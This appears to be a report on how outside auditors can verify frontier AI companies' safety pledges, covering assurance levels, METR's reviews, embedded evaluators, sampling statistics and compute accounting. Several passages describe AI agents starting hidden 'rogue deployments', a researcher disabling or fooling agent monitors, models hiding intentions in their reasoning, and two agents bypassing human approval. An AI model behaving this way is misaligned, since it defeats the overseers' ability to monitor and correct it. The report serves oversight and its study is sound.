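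Whether AAL-2 is enough depends on how likely deception is. In the disputes over OpenAI, Google and xAI, nobody produced evidence that a company had forged a record, and an AAL-2 audit could have settled most of the factual questions. But a company has more reason to hide a breach if admitting it would stop a major release. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. If every company followed that advice, auditors would catch many mistakes but would still be assuming that nobody was deliberately deceiving them.

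### How a correct finding can mislead

An auditor can also misjudge a company despite being right about everything they examined. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of what they call *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor treats one part of a company as enough to judge the whole.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible system and overlooking the others. A developer may have dozens of models in use, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the company tested its main chatbot before release, while a partner was already using a preview that nobody had tested. The finding is evidence that the company kept a pledge about the chatbot, but only weak evidence that it kept a pledge to test every model.

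*Configuration drift* happens when a developer changes the settings around a model after the audit. Suppose a developer pledges to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and the auditor confirms that the developer's filter does so. Two weeks later, engineers relax the filter because it is also blocking legitimate security researchers. The model has not changed, but the auditor's finding no longer describes what customers are using.

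A system may also be unsafe even though each component passes when an auditor tests it separately. For example, suppose a company pledges that AI agents will not change its live software without human approval. The auditor confirms that the agent making changes always asks for approval and that the software rejects unapproved changes. If the company has also given a second agent permission to approve changes, the two agents can alter the software with no human involved.

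*Boundary mismatch* is a security problem. A company may protect its public service with strict logins and usage limits but keep the model's weights on research servers that hundreds of employees can reach. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and they suspect there are more cases.

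One proposed remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. Few auditors could do this now. In the meantime, auditors can list in their reports the systems and settings they covered and the assumptions behind their conclusions, so readers know when a finding no longer applies.

The timing of access matters too. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking to place its own staff inside AI companies. But the argument is sound for any pledge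 about internal use, since a company may break such a pledge before it releases the model.

### Which records to ask for

Homewood and colleagues sort the information a reviewer could use into four types. For the pledge about the safety committee, each would reveal something different:

- *Structural information* describes how a company intends to govern itself, for example in public policies and organization charts. It would tell the reviewer that the committee exists and who sits on it.
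- *Procedural information* covers how the company puts its policies into practice, and includes internal reports and system documentation. The reviewer could read the committee's procedures and the report it approved.
- *Operational information* concerns how people carry out those procedures, which the reviewer can learn from staff interviews and inquiries outside the company. An employee might say that the committee met a week after the team started using the model.
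- *Technical information* comes from the models and infrastructure, including monitoring systems and code. Access logs could show exactly when the first employee used the model.

Homewood and colleagues offer companies a minimalist package that uses only structural information. This information can show that a company has a rule, but not that anyone followed it, so the package is barely a compliance review. The middle package adds procedural information and staff interviews, and the comprehensive one uses all four types of information.

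Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees interviewed by a reviewer may disclose problems they have not reported to senior management. They also warn that employees may censor themselves. An auditor who can compare interviews with logs is in a much better position than one who has only one of them.

### What companies have shown METR

The best public record of what companies let outsiders see comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. Two of the reports cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

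Brundage and colleagues consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample test data and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability.

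Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to leave out its real intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR caught the mistake with limited access by asking a precise question, but only because Anthropic was willing to look for the answer.

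METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective compute it had used for its newer model than for earlier ones. To check Anthropic's checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially conflict with the company's.

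The review also introduced a useful way to deal with redactions. Anthropic let METR read the hidden passages and say publicly whether hiding them was reasonable, provided that METR did not reveal what they contained. METR considered:

1. how much Anthropic had redacted, and what kind of information it was;
2. whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly;
3. whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
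4. whether any hidden information was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied the same criteria to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

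California could use this method to check the redactions that developers have to justify under SB 53, because a reviewer who has seen the redacted text can test the justification in a way the public cannot. The method does not help with information that the company never put in the report. METR noted that Anthropic had privately told it various things that the report left out, and that METR had not assessed whether each omission was appropriate.

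METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for the March review. Some answers reduced its concerns, while others revealed problems. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks, and Anthropic had given those a basic human check. METR also examined a staff survey in which none of the 16 participants believed that the model could soon be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them.

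In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim, based on its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

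These reviews show that an auditor can criticize a company that controls its access. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the March review but did not use it. METR reworded one passage to protect confidential information, which did not affect the review's major conclusions. But the public might not learn of a review that a company had blocked, so the published reviews may be more favorable to companies than reviews overall.

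METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to find it and shut it down.

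A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If Anthropic had also been monitoring the researcher's notes, it would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A company document could not have established either point. An auditor checking a pledge to monitor internal use could confirm from such a document that a monitor exists, but would need access like the researcher's to find out whether it works.

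The companies could not veto the Frontier Risk Report, but they had other ways to limit what it revealed. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

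All of this work assessed risk much more than compliance. METR could confirm how models performed in its own tests, what Anthropic's redacted passages said and whether the company's evidence supported its arguments. It did not set out to check whether a company had followed each step of its release policy. The closest it came was asking Anthropic in 2025 about whistleblower reports. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage risks. This is the company's own statement, and it could be true even if employees had seen a breach and not reported it.

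### The move inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic offered a METR team much deeper, "employee-like access" and said that METR would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

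METR conducted its next published review under an earlier agreement that still included a veto, rather than under these terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. It appeared five days after Anthropic's announcement, so readers could easily have thought METR had more access than it did.

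OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the resulting pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

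Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One claim Apollo will examine is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. To confirm this, Apollo would need good reason to think it had seen all the relevant activity. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which may prevent Apollo from reaching a firm answer.

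The terms also limit what Apollo can publish from interviews. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but it also gives management a say over evidence that may contradict management. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but argues that the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise.

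AAL-1 was already feasible when Brundage and colleagues gave their dates for the levels. The Frontier Risk Report came out within their window for AAL-2 and had some of that level's features, including months of work and access to extensive non-public information. METR's new access at Anthropic could support AAL-2 conclusions about compliance if METR uses it to compare release decisions with the company's policy. AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027 because it requires engagements of several years and the authority to examine anything, whereas OpenAI's assessors have tasks of limited scope and pilots that last weeks or months. AAL-4 would require new technical systems as well as permission to inspect.

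### The case for limiting access

Developers have reasons to limit what auditors can see. An auditor with deep access could learn how to steal a model, how the company trains it or when it plans to release the next one. Anthropic says it cannot publish some information because malicious actors could use it, and gives compute and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. An auditor would need those details to check a pledge about compute. Brundage and colleagues add that secrets could pass between competing companies that share an auditor, and that privacy and export control laws may restrict who can see some material.

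Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The danger is real, but the count includes third parties other than auditors, and it can't be converted into a risk per audit without knowing how many third parties had access. Their main example is also weak. They write that an Amazon Web Services insider discovered a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to reach data belonging to the bank Capital One. At the 2022 trial, US prosecutors said that a former Amazon employee had found misconfigured accounts with a scanning tool she had built, which would mean the breach had nothing to do with a review.

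Attackers target AI auditors too. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. As auditors gain access to unreleased models and internal documents, they will become more attractive to the people who try to break into AI companies.

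Other industries have developed safeguards that address much of this. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on laptops that it secures and monitors. The company can vet them as it would its own staff, limit each person to the files they need and record what they open. In mergers, "clean teams" study a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where that data would give them an unfair advantage. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks. Cryptographic methods may eventually let an auditor check some facts without seeing the underlying data. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have run early trials of software that protects both sides' secrets during evaluations, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

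Some of these safeguards can weaken an audit. If the company can see every file an auditor opens, it can work out what the auditor suspects and prepare for the next question. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the auditor's tests. Homewood and colleagues, however, want a record of the auditor's activity. A company could meet both requests if its security staff kept the record and shared it with the teams under review only to investigate a suspected leak.

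Money is a weaker objection for the largest developers. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. Staff time may be the larger burden. Senior managers have to negotiate terms, lawyers have to check documents, and engineers have to sit for interviews and find records that may be scattered across several teams. Some of this work takes as much time at a small company as at a large one. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the review, involving lawyers early and, if necessary, choosing a narrower review.

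Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that, in negotiations, both companies sought control over what auditors publish, citing the need to protect confidential information. Confidentiality is a good reason to let a company redact a trade secret, but not to let it suppress an unfavorable conclusion or keep the secret from an auditor who has agreed not to publish it.

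### The least access for each kind of pledge

The table below lists the minimum assurance level for each pledge, as implied by Brundage and colleagues' descriptions. They do not assign levels to particular pledges themselves. The second column applies if the company keeps its records honestly, though its staff may have made mistakes. The third applies if the company may be hiding something.

| Pledge | If the company is honest | If it may be hiding something |
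|---|---|---|
| "We ran test X before releasing this model." | The original test log, and a way to match the tested model to the released one (AAL-2) | Direct access to the testing system (AAL-3), or tamper-evident logs if the company might forge or backdate entries (AAL-4) |
| "Every model we released passed our safety review." | The company's list of releases, including partner previews and updates, with the review for each (AAL-2) | A direct view of all deployments, to find any that are missing from the list (AAL-3) |
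| "We did no training run above size Y." | Records of how the company allocated its compute over the whole period (AAL-2) | Accounts that cover all its chips, including rented ones (AAL-3), and checks on the chips if it might falsify the accounts (AAL-4) |
| "A fifth of our compute goes to safety." | Total compute, compute per project, and the company's definition of safety work (AAL-2) | Independent evidence of the total, and authority to inspect what the safety projects ran (AAL-3) |
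| "If a model reaches capability Z, we will add safeguard W before using it." | Tests of the model without its safeguards, the decision record, and the dates of first use and of the safeguard (AAL-2) | Access to all internal models and logs of their use (AAL-3) |

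## How many records must an auditor sample?

An auditor with AAL-2 access reads samples of a company's logs because a year of logs may contain millions of entries. Software can check every entry against a simple rule, such as a time limit. Sampling matters when a person has to investigate each record, for example to judge whether staff were right to dismiss an alert as false.

The number of records an auditor needs depends on how rare a breach they want to catch. A few hundred records are enough to test a routine rule that staff break one time in a hundred. If the company broke its pledge only once, the auditor has to read nearly every record to catch it.

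### Catching at least one breach

Suppose staff dismissed thousands of alerts last year, and a fraction p of the dismissals were unjustified. A dismissal that the auditor picks at random is justified with probability 1 − p, so n random picks are all justified with probability (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad dismissal, the auditor needs that probability to be 5 percent or less:

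(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 percent of the dismissals are bad, the formula gives 298.07, so the auditor needs 299 records. The number falls to 59 if 5 percent are bad and rises to 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest derive the formula for checking election results and give a shortcut called the Rule of Three, which is to take a sample large enough that you would expect it to contain three bad records. If 1 percent are bad, that means 300 records.

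The formula does not include the total number of records, so a sample of 299 works about as well for 50 million records as for 50,000.

If all 299 sampled dismissals turn out to be justified, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all dismissals were bad. If 1 percent or more were bad, at least 95 percent of such samples would include at least one bad dismissal. The result does not mean that the company is 95 percent likely to have complied fully, since hundreds of bad dismissals could easily remain among 100,000.

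The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognizes a breach when they see one, that the company could not predict which records the auditor would pick, and that the list of records is complete.

### One breach among thousands

The formula above allows the auditor to pick the same record twice, which hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the total. For rare breaches, the auditor needs the exact formula. If b of N records are bad, a sample of n different records misses all of them with probability C(N − b, n) / C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n records from N. When only one record is bad, this simplifies to 1 − n/N, so the chance of finding the breach equals the share of the records that the auditor reads. A 95 percent chance therefore requires reading 95 percent of them.

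The table applies a close approximation by Aslam and colleagues to a company with 10,000 records.

| Breaches among 10,000 records | Records to read for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 294 |
| 10 | 2,588 |
| 2 | 7,764 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

A flat rule such as "check 1 percent of the records" makes little sense. In *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, Rivest (2006) calculates that checking 1 percent gives a 95 percent chance of finding a bad record only if there are at least about 300 of them. He suggests starting from the smallest number of breaches that would matter. In an election with 400 precincts and a winning margin of 1 percent, someone who altered at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct would have to corrupt 10 precincts to change the result. Officials would need to check 103 precincts to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the corrupted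 ones.

Nuclear inspectors reason the same way. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training text on the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies of low-enriched uranium. Someone who wanted enough uranium for a possible weapon would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies. The agency accepts a 50 percent chance of detection for this material, so inspectors need to measure only five assemblies. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into a weapon, it requires 90 percent.

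Sampling is not enough to verify a pledge not to do any training run above a certain size, because one run is enough to break it. The auditor has to check every run or look for an oversized run's effect on the company's total compute. The inspectors count all 100 assemblies but measure only five. An AI auditor could similarly ask for a short entry on every training run and investigate only some of them in depth.

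### Sampling by size or risk

An auditor can sample far fewer records than the table suggests if only large breaches matter. Suppose a developer pledges that a committee will approve every training run. It does 10,000 runs in a year, and the only unapproved one uses 5 percent of the year's compute. An auditor who samples runs has to read 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the auditor instead picks chip-hours at random and looks up the run each belongs to, every pick has a 5 percent chance of landing on the unapproved run, and 59 picks are enough. This works only if the log gives the run's true size.

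Financial auditors commonly sample this way, using dollars instead of chip-hours, according to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a version that estimates the share of a company's money that its accounts misstate. An auditor who wanted complete certainty would read the largest transactions first and stop when the rest were too small to matter. By accepting, say, a 1 percent chance of error, the auditor can sample at random and often stop much earlier. The same method could test a pledge to use a fifth of compute for safety, by estimating how much of the compute labeled as safety research went to something else.

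Shekhar and colleagues' method also lets the auditor use risk scores, such as an AI system's estimate of how badly each transaction is misstated. Accurate scores reduce the number of records a person has to examine. If the scores turn out to be unrelated to the actual errors, the method gradually stops using them, and the stated confidence level still holds.

Suppose an auditor is 90 percent sure that the only breach in 10,000 records is among 500 rushed approvals. Reading those 500 gives a 90 percent chance of finding it, compared with 5 percent for a random 500. But that chance isn't guaranteed, because a company that knows which records look risky to the auditor can make sure the breach is somewhere else. The auditor should therefore draw at least part of the sample at random from all the records.

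### How a company could game repeated audits

Companies report some figures regularly, which gives them time to learn an auditor's habits. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds, modeled on six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. A higher figure makes the company look better. They test five ways of misreporting:

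- *Delay:* the company reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- *Drift:* it adds 5 percentage points to the truth every time.
- *Cherry-picking:* it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- *Attrition:* when the true figure is below 40 percent, it adds 5 points and bases the report on 100 records instead of 1,000.
- *Off-audit drift:* it reports honestly in rounds when it expects an audit and adds 5 points in the others.

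They test these against five audit policies: a single audit, an audit every third round, audits in four random rounds, an audit every third round with a minimum sample size, and an escalation policy. Under the escalation policy, the auditor plans only two audits but audits every later round if it finds a gap of more than 4 points. The company knows the schedule in all the main tests, even when the audit rounds are chosen at random.

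In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if

|reported − true| > ε + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here r is the reported figure, n is the number of records behind it, and ε is any extra error the auditor tolerates. The square-root term allows for chance, because an honest estimate from a small sample can easily be a few points off.

Suppose the true figure is 45 percent, the company reports 50 percent, and ε is zero. With 1,000 records, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 points, so the auditor flags the 5-point misstatement. With 100 records, the margin is 9.8 points and the misstatement passes, as it would with any sample of 384 records or fewer.

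A company can escape this rule in two ways. In a *coverage failure*, it misreports in a round that nobody audits. In a *granularity failure*, the auditor checks the round but has so little evidence that the misstatement falls within the margin of error. More frequent audits reduce coverage failures but not granularity failures.

The table shows when the auditor first flags each of three kinds of misreporting. The attrition column comes from simulations in which the true figure starts at 30 percent, so that the company uses thin evidence throughout.

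| Audit policy | Drift | Attrition | Off-audit drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | Round 6 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | Round 3 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, announced | Round 2.3 on average | Never | Never |
| Every third round, at least 500 records | Round 3 | Round 3 | Never |
| Escalation after a suspicious gap | Round 5 | Never | Never |

With the minimum sample size, auditors detect attrition at the first audit, but they would also flag an honest company that had only 400 relevant records. The benchmark lets the company decide how many records to use, so auditors could avoid much of this problem by drawing the sample themselves.

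Escalation halves the misreporting that goes unaudited under drift, compared with an audit every third round. Under attrition, the auditor sees the 5-point gap in round 5 and audits every later round, but never formally flags the gap because the margin stays too wide. Off-audit drift never triggers escalation because the company is honest in both planned audits.

Burnat and Davidson then keep the random schedule private. In all 30 simulations, the auditor catches both a company that adds 5 points every time and one that guesses the four audit rounds and reports honestly only in those. The second result is unsurprising, since there are 495 possible schedules and the company escapes only if it guesses all four rounds right. They did not test a private schedule together with a minimum sample size, which would be the natural way to address both failures.

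Repeated audits also produce more false alarms. The rule has about a 5 percent chance of flagging an honest company in a single audit, but a 17 to 20 percent chance of doing so at least once in four audits. A stricter test lowers the four-audit chance to 6.5 percent or less, but an auditor who checks every third round then takes about a round and a half longer to catch cherry-picking.

All the data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose some of the numbers to make the failures appear. They did not assign payoffs to the company or the auditor, or solve for an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can against the other. The benchmark shows that particular tricks defeat particular audit policies, but it does not estimate how often companies use those tricks.

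### Announced and secret schedules

There is evidence that people behave differently when they know when they will be monitored. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long published the days on which many of its air-quality monitors run. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution on those days with pollution on the days between them. Around monitors that ran every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when a county had recently been close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had been good. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or after a monitor was retired. This pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the schedule.

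The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) recommended restricting access to the monitoring schedule, and the agency agreed. Monitoring on random dates would have cost more because technicians have to visit many of the monitors to collect filters. An auditor with remote access to an AI company's logs can choose records at random at almost no cost.

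A secret schedule doesn't help if the company controls when the monitor works. The Inspector General found that pollution was about 4 percent higher on days when daily monitors were offline. Local agencies generally have to submit only 75 percent of scheduled readings, so they could plan maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The Inspector General found no proof that any site had done this, but EPA checks would be unlikely to reveal it. In one audit, staff examined about 20 data points from a district that would have submitted an estimated 446,004 on fine particles alone. Even if they had picked those 20 at random and found nothing wrong, they could have ruled out only breach rates above about 14 percent.

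The estimated total included 2,964 codes for why a reading was missing. A random sample of 299 of those would have been a much better test for gaps timed to hide violations. Someone auditing an AI developer should likewise sample the periods when the developer's monitoring was down and check what its models were doing then.

In some economic models, predictable inspections work better than surprise ones. Ball and Knoepfle, in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, model an employer who inspects a worker to keep him working. Random inspections are best if the work mainly prevents breakdowns, while predictable ones are best if it mainly produces breakthroughs. Most AI safeguards are meant to prevent breakdowns, which favors random checks. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that predictable inspections achieve maximum compliance in a model where the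 inspected party can also report its own breaches. Inspections stop during periods of self-reported non-compliance. Penalties also matter in such models, so the case for surprise inspections is strongest where a company can easily comply just for the day of an inspection and has little reason to report its own breaches.

### When noise protects the records

Some of the records an auditor needs, such as customers' conversations with a model, contain private information. One solution is to give the auditor only statistics with random noise added. Under *differential privacy*, the noise must be large enough that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. In the basic version, the probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε here is the *privacy budget*, so a smaller budget requires more noise.

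The noise that differential privacy adds to statistics makes a breach in a single record unlikely to be detected. With a privacy budget of 1, changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 2.7. If the auditor's test gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, it can therefore detect a breach confined to one record at most 13.6 percent of the time. Noisy statistics are suitable for checking rates, such as how often a safeguard fails.

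Privacy protections also give a developer a reason to neglect the harms that the auditor measures least accurately. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who must divide a fixed privacy budget among several kinds of harm, so measuring one more accurately makes the figure for another noisier. The auditor also has limited capacity to follow up on the results. The developer sees how the auditor has divided both resources, then allocates its own effort to minimize the cost of that effort plus the harm that the audit is likely to expose.

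The paper's worked example has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1, and society cares three times as much about harm A as about B or C. If the auditor treats all three equally, the developer reduces each to 0.838. If the auditor puts 80 percent of the privacy budget and 60 percent of the follow-up into A, the developer reduces A to 0.687 but B and C only to 0.952. Compared with equal treatment, this lowers total harm weighted by importance by about 5 percent, from 4.19 to 3.97, but slightly raises the unweighted total.

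The developer's response can also make matters worse. Burnat and Davidson measure this with the *observability gap*, which gives a harm more weight the more it matters and the less the audit sees of it. They consider two harms that are equally large and take equal effort to reduce, where the harm that is harder to see matters at least as much as the other. They prove that if the developer uses its whole budget, its response leaves a larger gap than splitting its effort equally would.

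Where an auditor should look hardest can depend on how difficult each harm is to measure, as well as how large it is initially. Burnat and Davidson show that when two harms are equally large and important but one is harder to measure, the auditor can do better than an equal split by moving some of the privacy budget to that harm, because extra accuracy is worth more there.

They also propose an algorithm that predicts the developer's response and adjusts the audit to it. In simulations, it reduced the observability gap compared with an equal split by 5 to 14 percent when all harms mattered equally, and by 20 to 44 percent when some mattered more than others. When harms differed in importance, it also beat an audit based only on the importance of each harm by 13 to 20 percent. With the smallest privacy budget, all the methods did about equally well.

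These data are synthetic too, and the model assumes that the developer responds perfectly to an announced audit and cannot tamper with the noise. Nobody has tested whether real developers behave this way. An auditor using noisy statistics to check several pledges should still expect the least visible pledge to get the least attention, and could reserve some follow-up for it.

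## Can an outsider account for all of a company's computing power?

An auditor who samples a company's list of training runs can't learn about a run the company left off the list. But every run occupies chips for some time, so an auditor who knows how many chips the company has can look for chip-hours that the listed jobs don't account for.

### Balancing the books

Compute accounting compares a company's capacity with its records of use. Capacity is the number of chips the company owns or rents, multiplied by the hours in the period. The records of use are the job logs, plus an allowance for chips that were off, broken or waiting for work:

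chips × hours = chip-hours of logged jobs + idle chip-hours

To express either side in arithmetic operations, the auditor multiplies it by the chip's top speed and by its *utilization*, the share of that speed the software achieves. Utilization is usually well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The figure for a company's total computing capacity must come from a different source than its usage logs. If the company calculates capacity by adding up its logs, the two totals will always match, even if a cluster (a group of linked chips) was never connected to the logging system and is missing from both.

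*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work in the same way. The auditor has to verify that the compute they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that even pledges that don't mention compute depend on both checks. For example, if a company pledges to keep a new model from its staff for a month, the auditor must confirm that no internal job is running the model and that the company has no unmonitored chips that could run it.

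In Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), every entry in the log would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. An entry for a research job would also identify its owner, its code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for ordinary use of a model would identify the model and the amount of text it processed. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and publish the totals every two weeks. Dean and Larsen suggest first making the disclosure part of the company's SB 53 framework, so that misreporting carries a penalty.

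In the example disclosure, 7 percent of compute is idle. This includes spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in service. All of these are legitimate, but a company could also hide a job by reporting the chips running it as idle. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the chips were really idle, such as their power consumption.

### Outside records of capacity

Several other parties hold records that an auditor can compare with the company's figures.

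| Record | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Roughly how many chips a company bought | Rented chips, resales and delays before installation |
| Cloud invoices | How many chip-hours a company rented, and when | What it ran on them; any provider the auditor does not know about |
| Electricity use | Whether a site was busy, and roughly how many chips it could be running | What the chips were doing; small discrepancies |
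| Network traffic | Whether large numbers of chips were working closely together | Jobs that fit on a small group of chips; unmonitored sites |
| Site visits | The number and type of chips present that day | Undisclosed sites; what the chips do after the visit |

Chip sales are the easiest of these for the public to study, but estimates based on them are imprecise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install after delivery. If installation takes six months, the estimate falls by 25%, to about 12 million.

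Chip ownership also doesn't show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that some developers mainly rent from cloud companies, while developers inside large technology companies get an allocation from the parent company. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, so an auditor who counted all of Google's chips as available to Google DeepMind would overstate DeepMind's compute. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The auditor and the developer have to agree on which company that compute is counted under, or it may not be counted at all.

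An auditor can use electricity readings to detect when a company greatly misreports its computing use, but not when the discrepancy is small. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips draws 140 megawatts. If the company used 2 percent of those chips for an unlisted job, the auditor would have to detect a difference of at most 2.8 megawatts, which ordinary changes in workload or cooling could easily obscure.

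An outsider can learn more about the type of work from network traffic. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers customers needs far less communication with the outside. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a data center into small groups of chips and restricting the traffic between them. An outsider could then verify that the site is not doing frontier training, or that the restrictions make training a model ten times the size of today's largest too expensive to be worthwhile. The design applies only to sites that the developer has declared, and it would offer little assurance about smaller training runs. Lucid Computing also sells verification technology.

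How ready these methods are depends on who is being audited. The United Nations (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future. But David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying treaties between rival states are not ready to deploy. If states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. An auditor of a cooperative company can start sooner, because the company can open its purchase records, invoices and job logs. Auditing a company that was trying to hide a cluster would be much harder.

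### The smallest run an auditor can rule out

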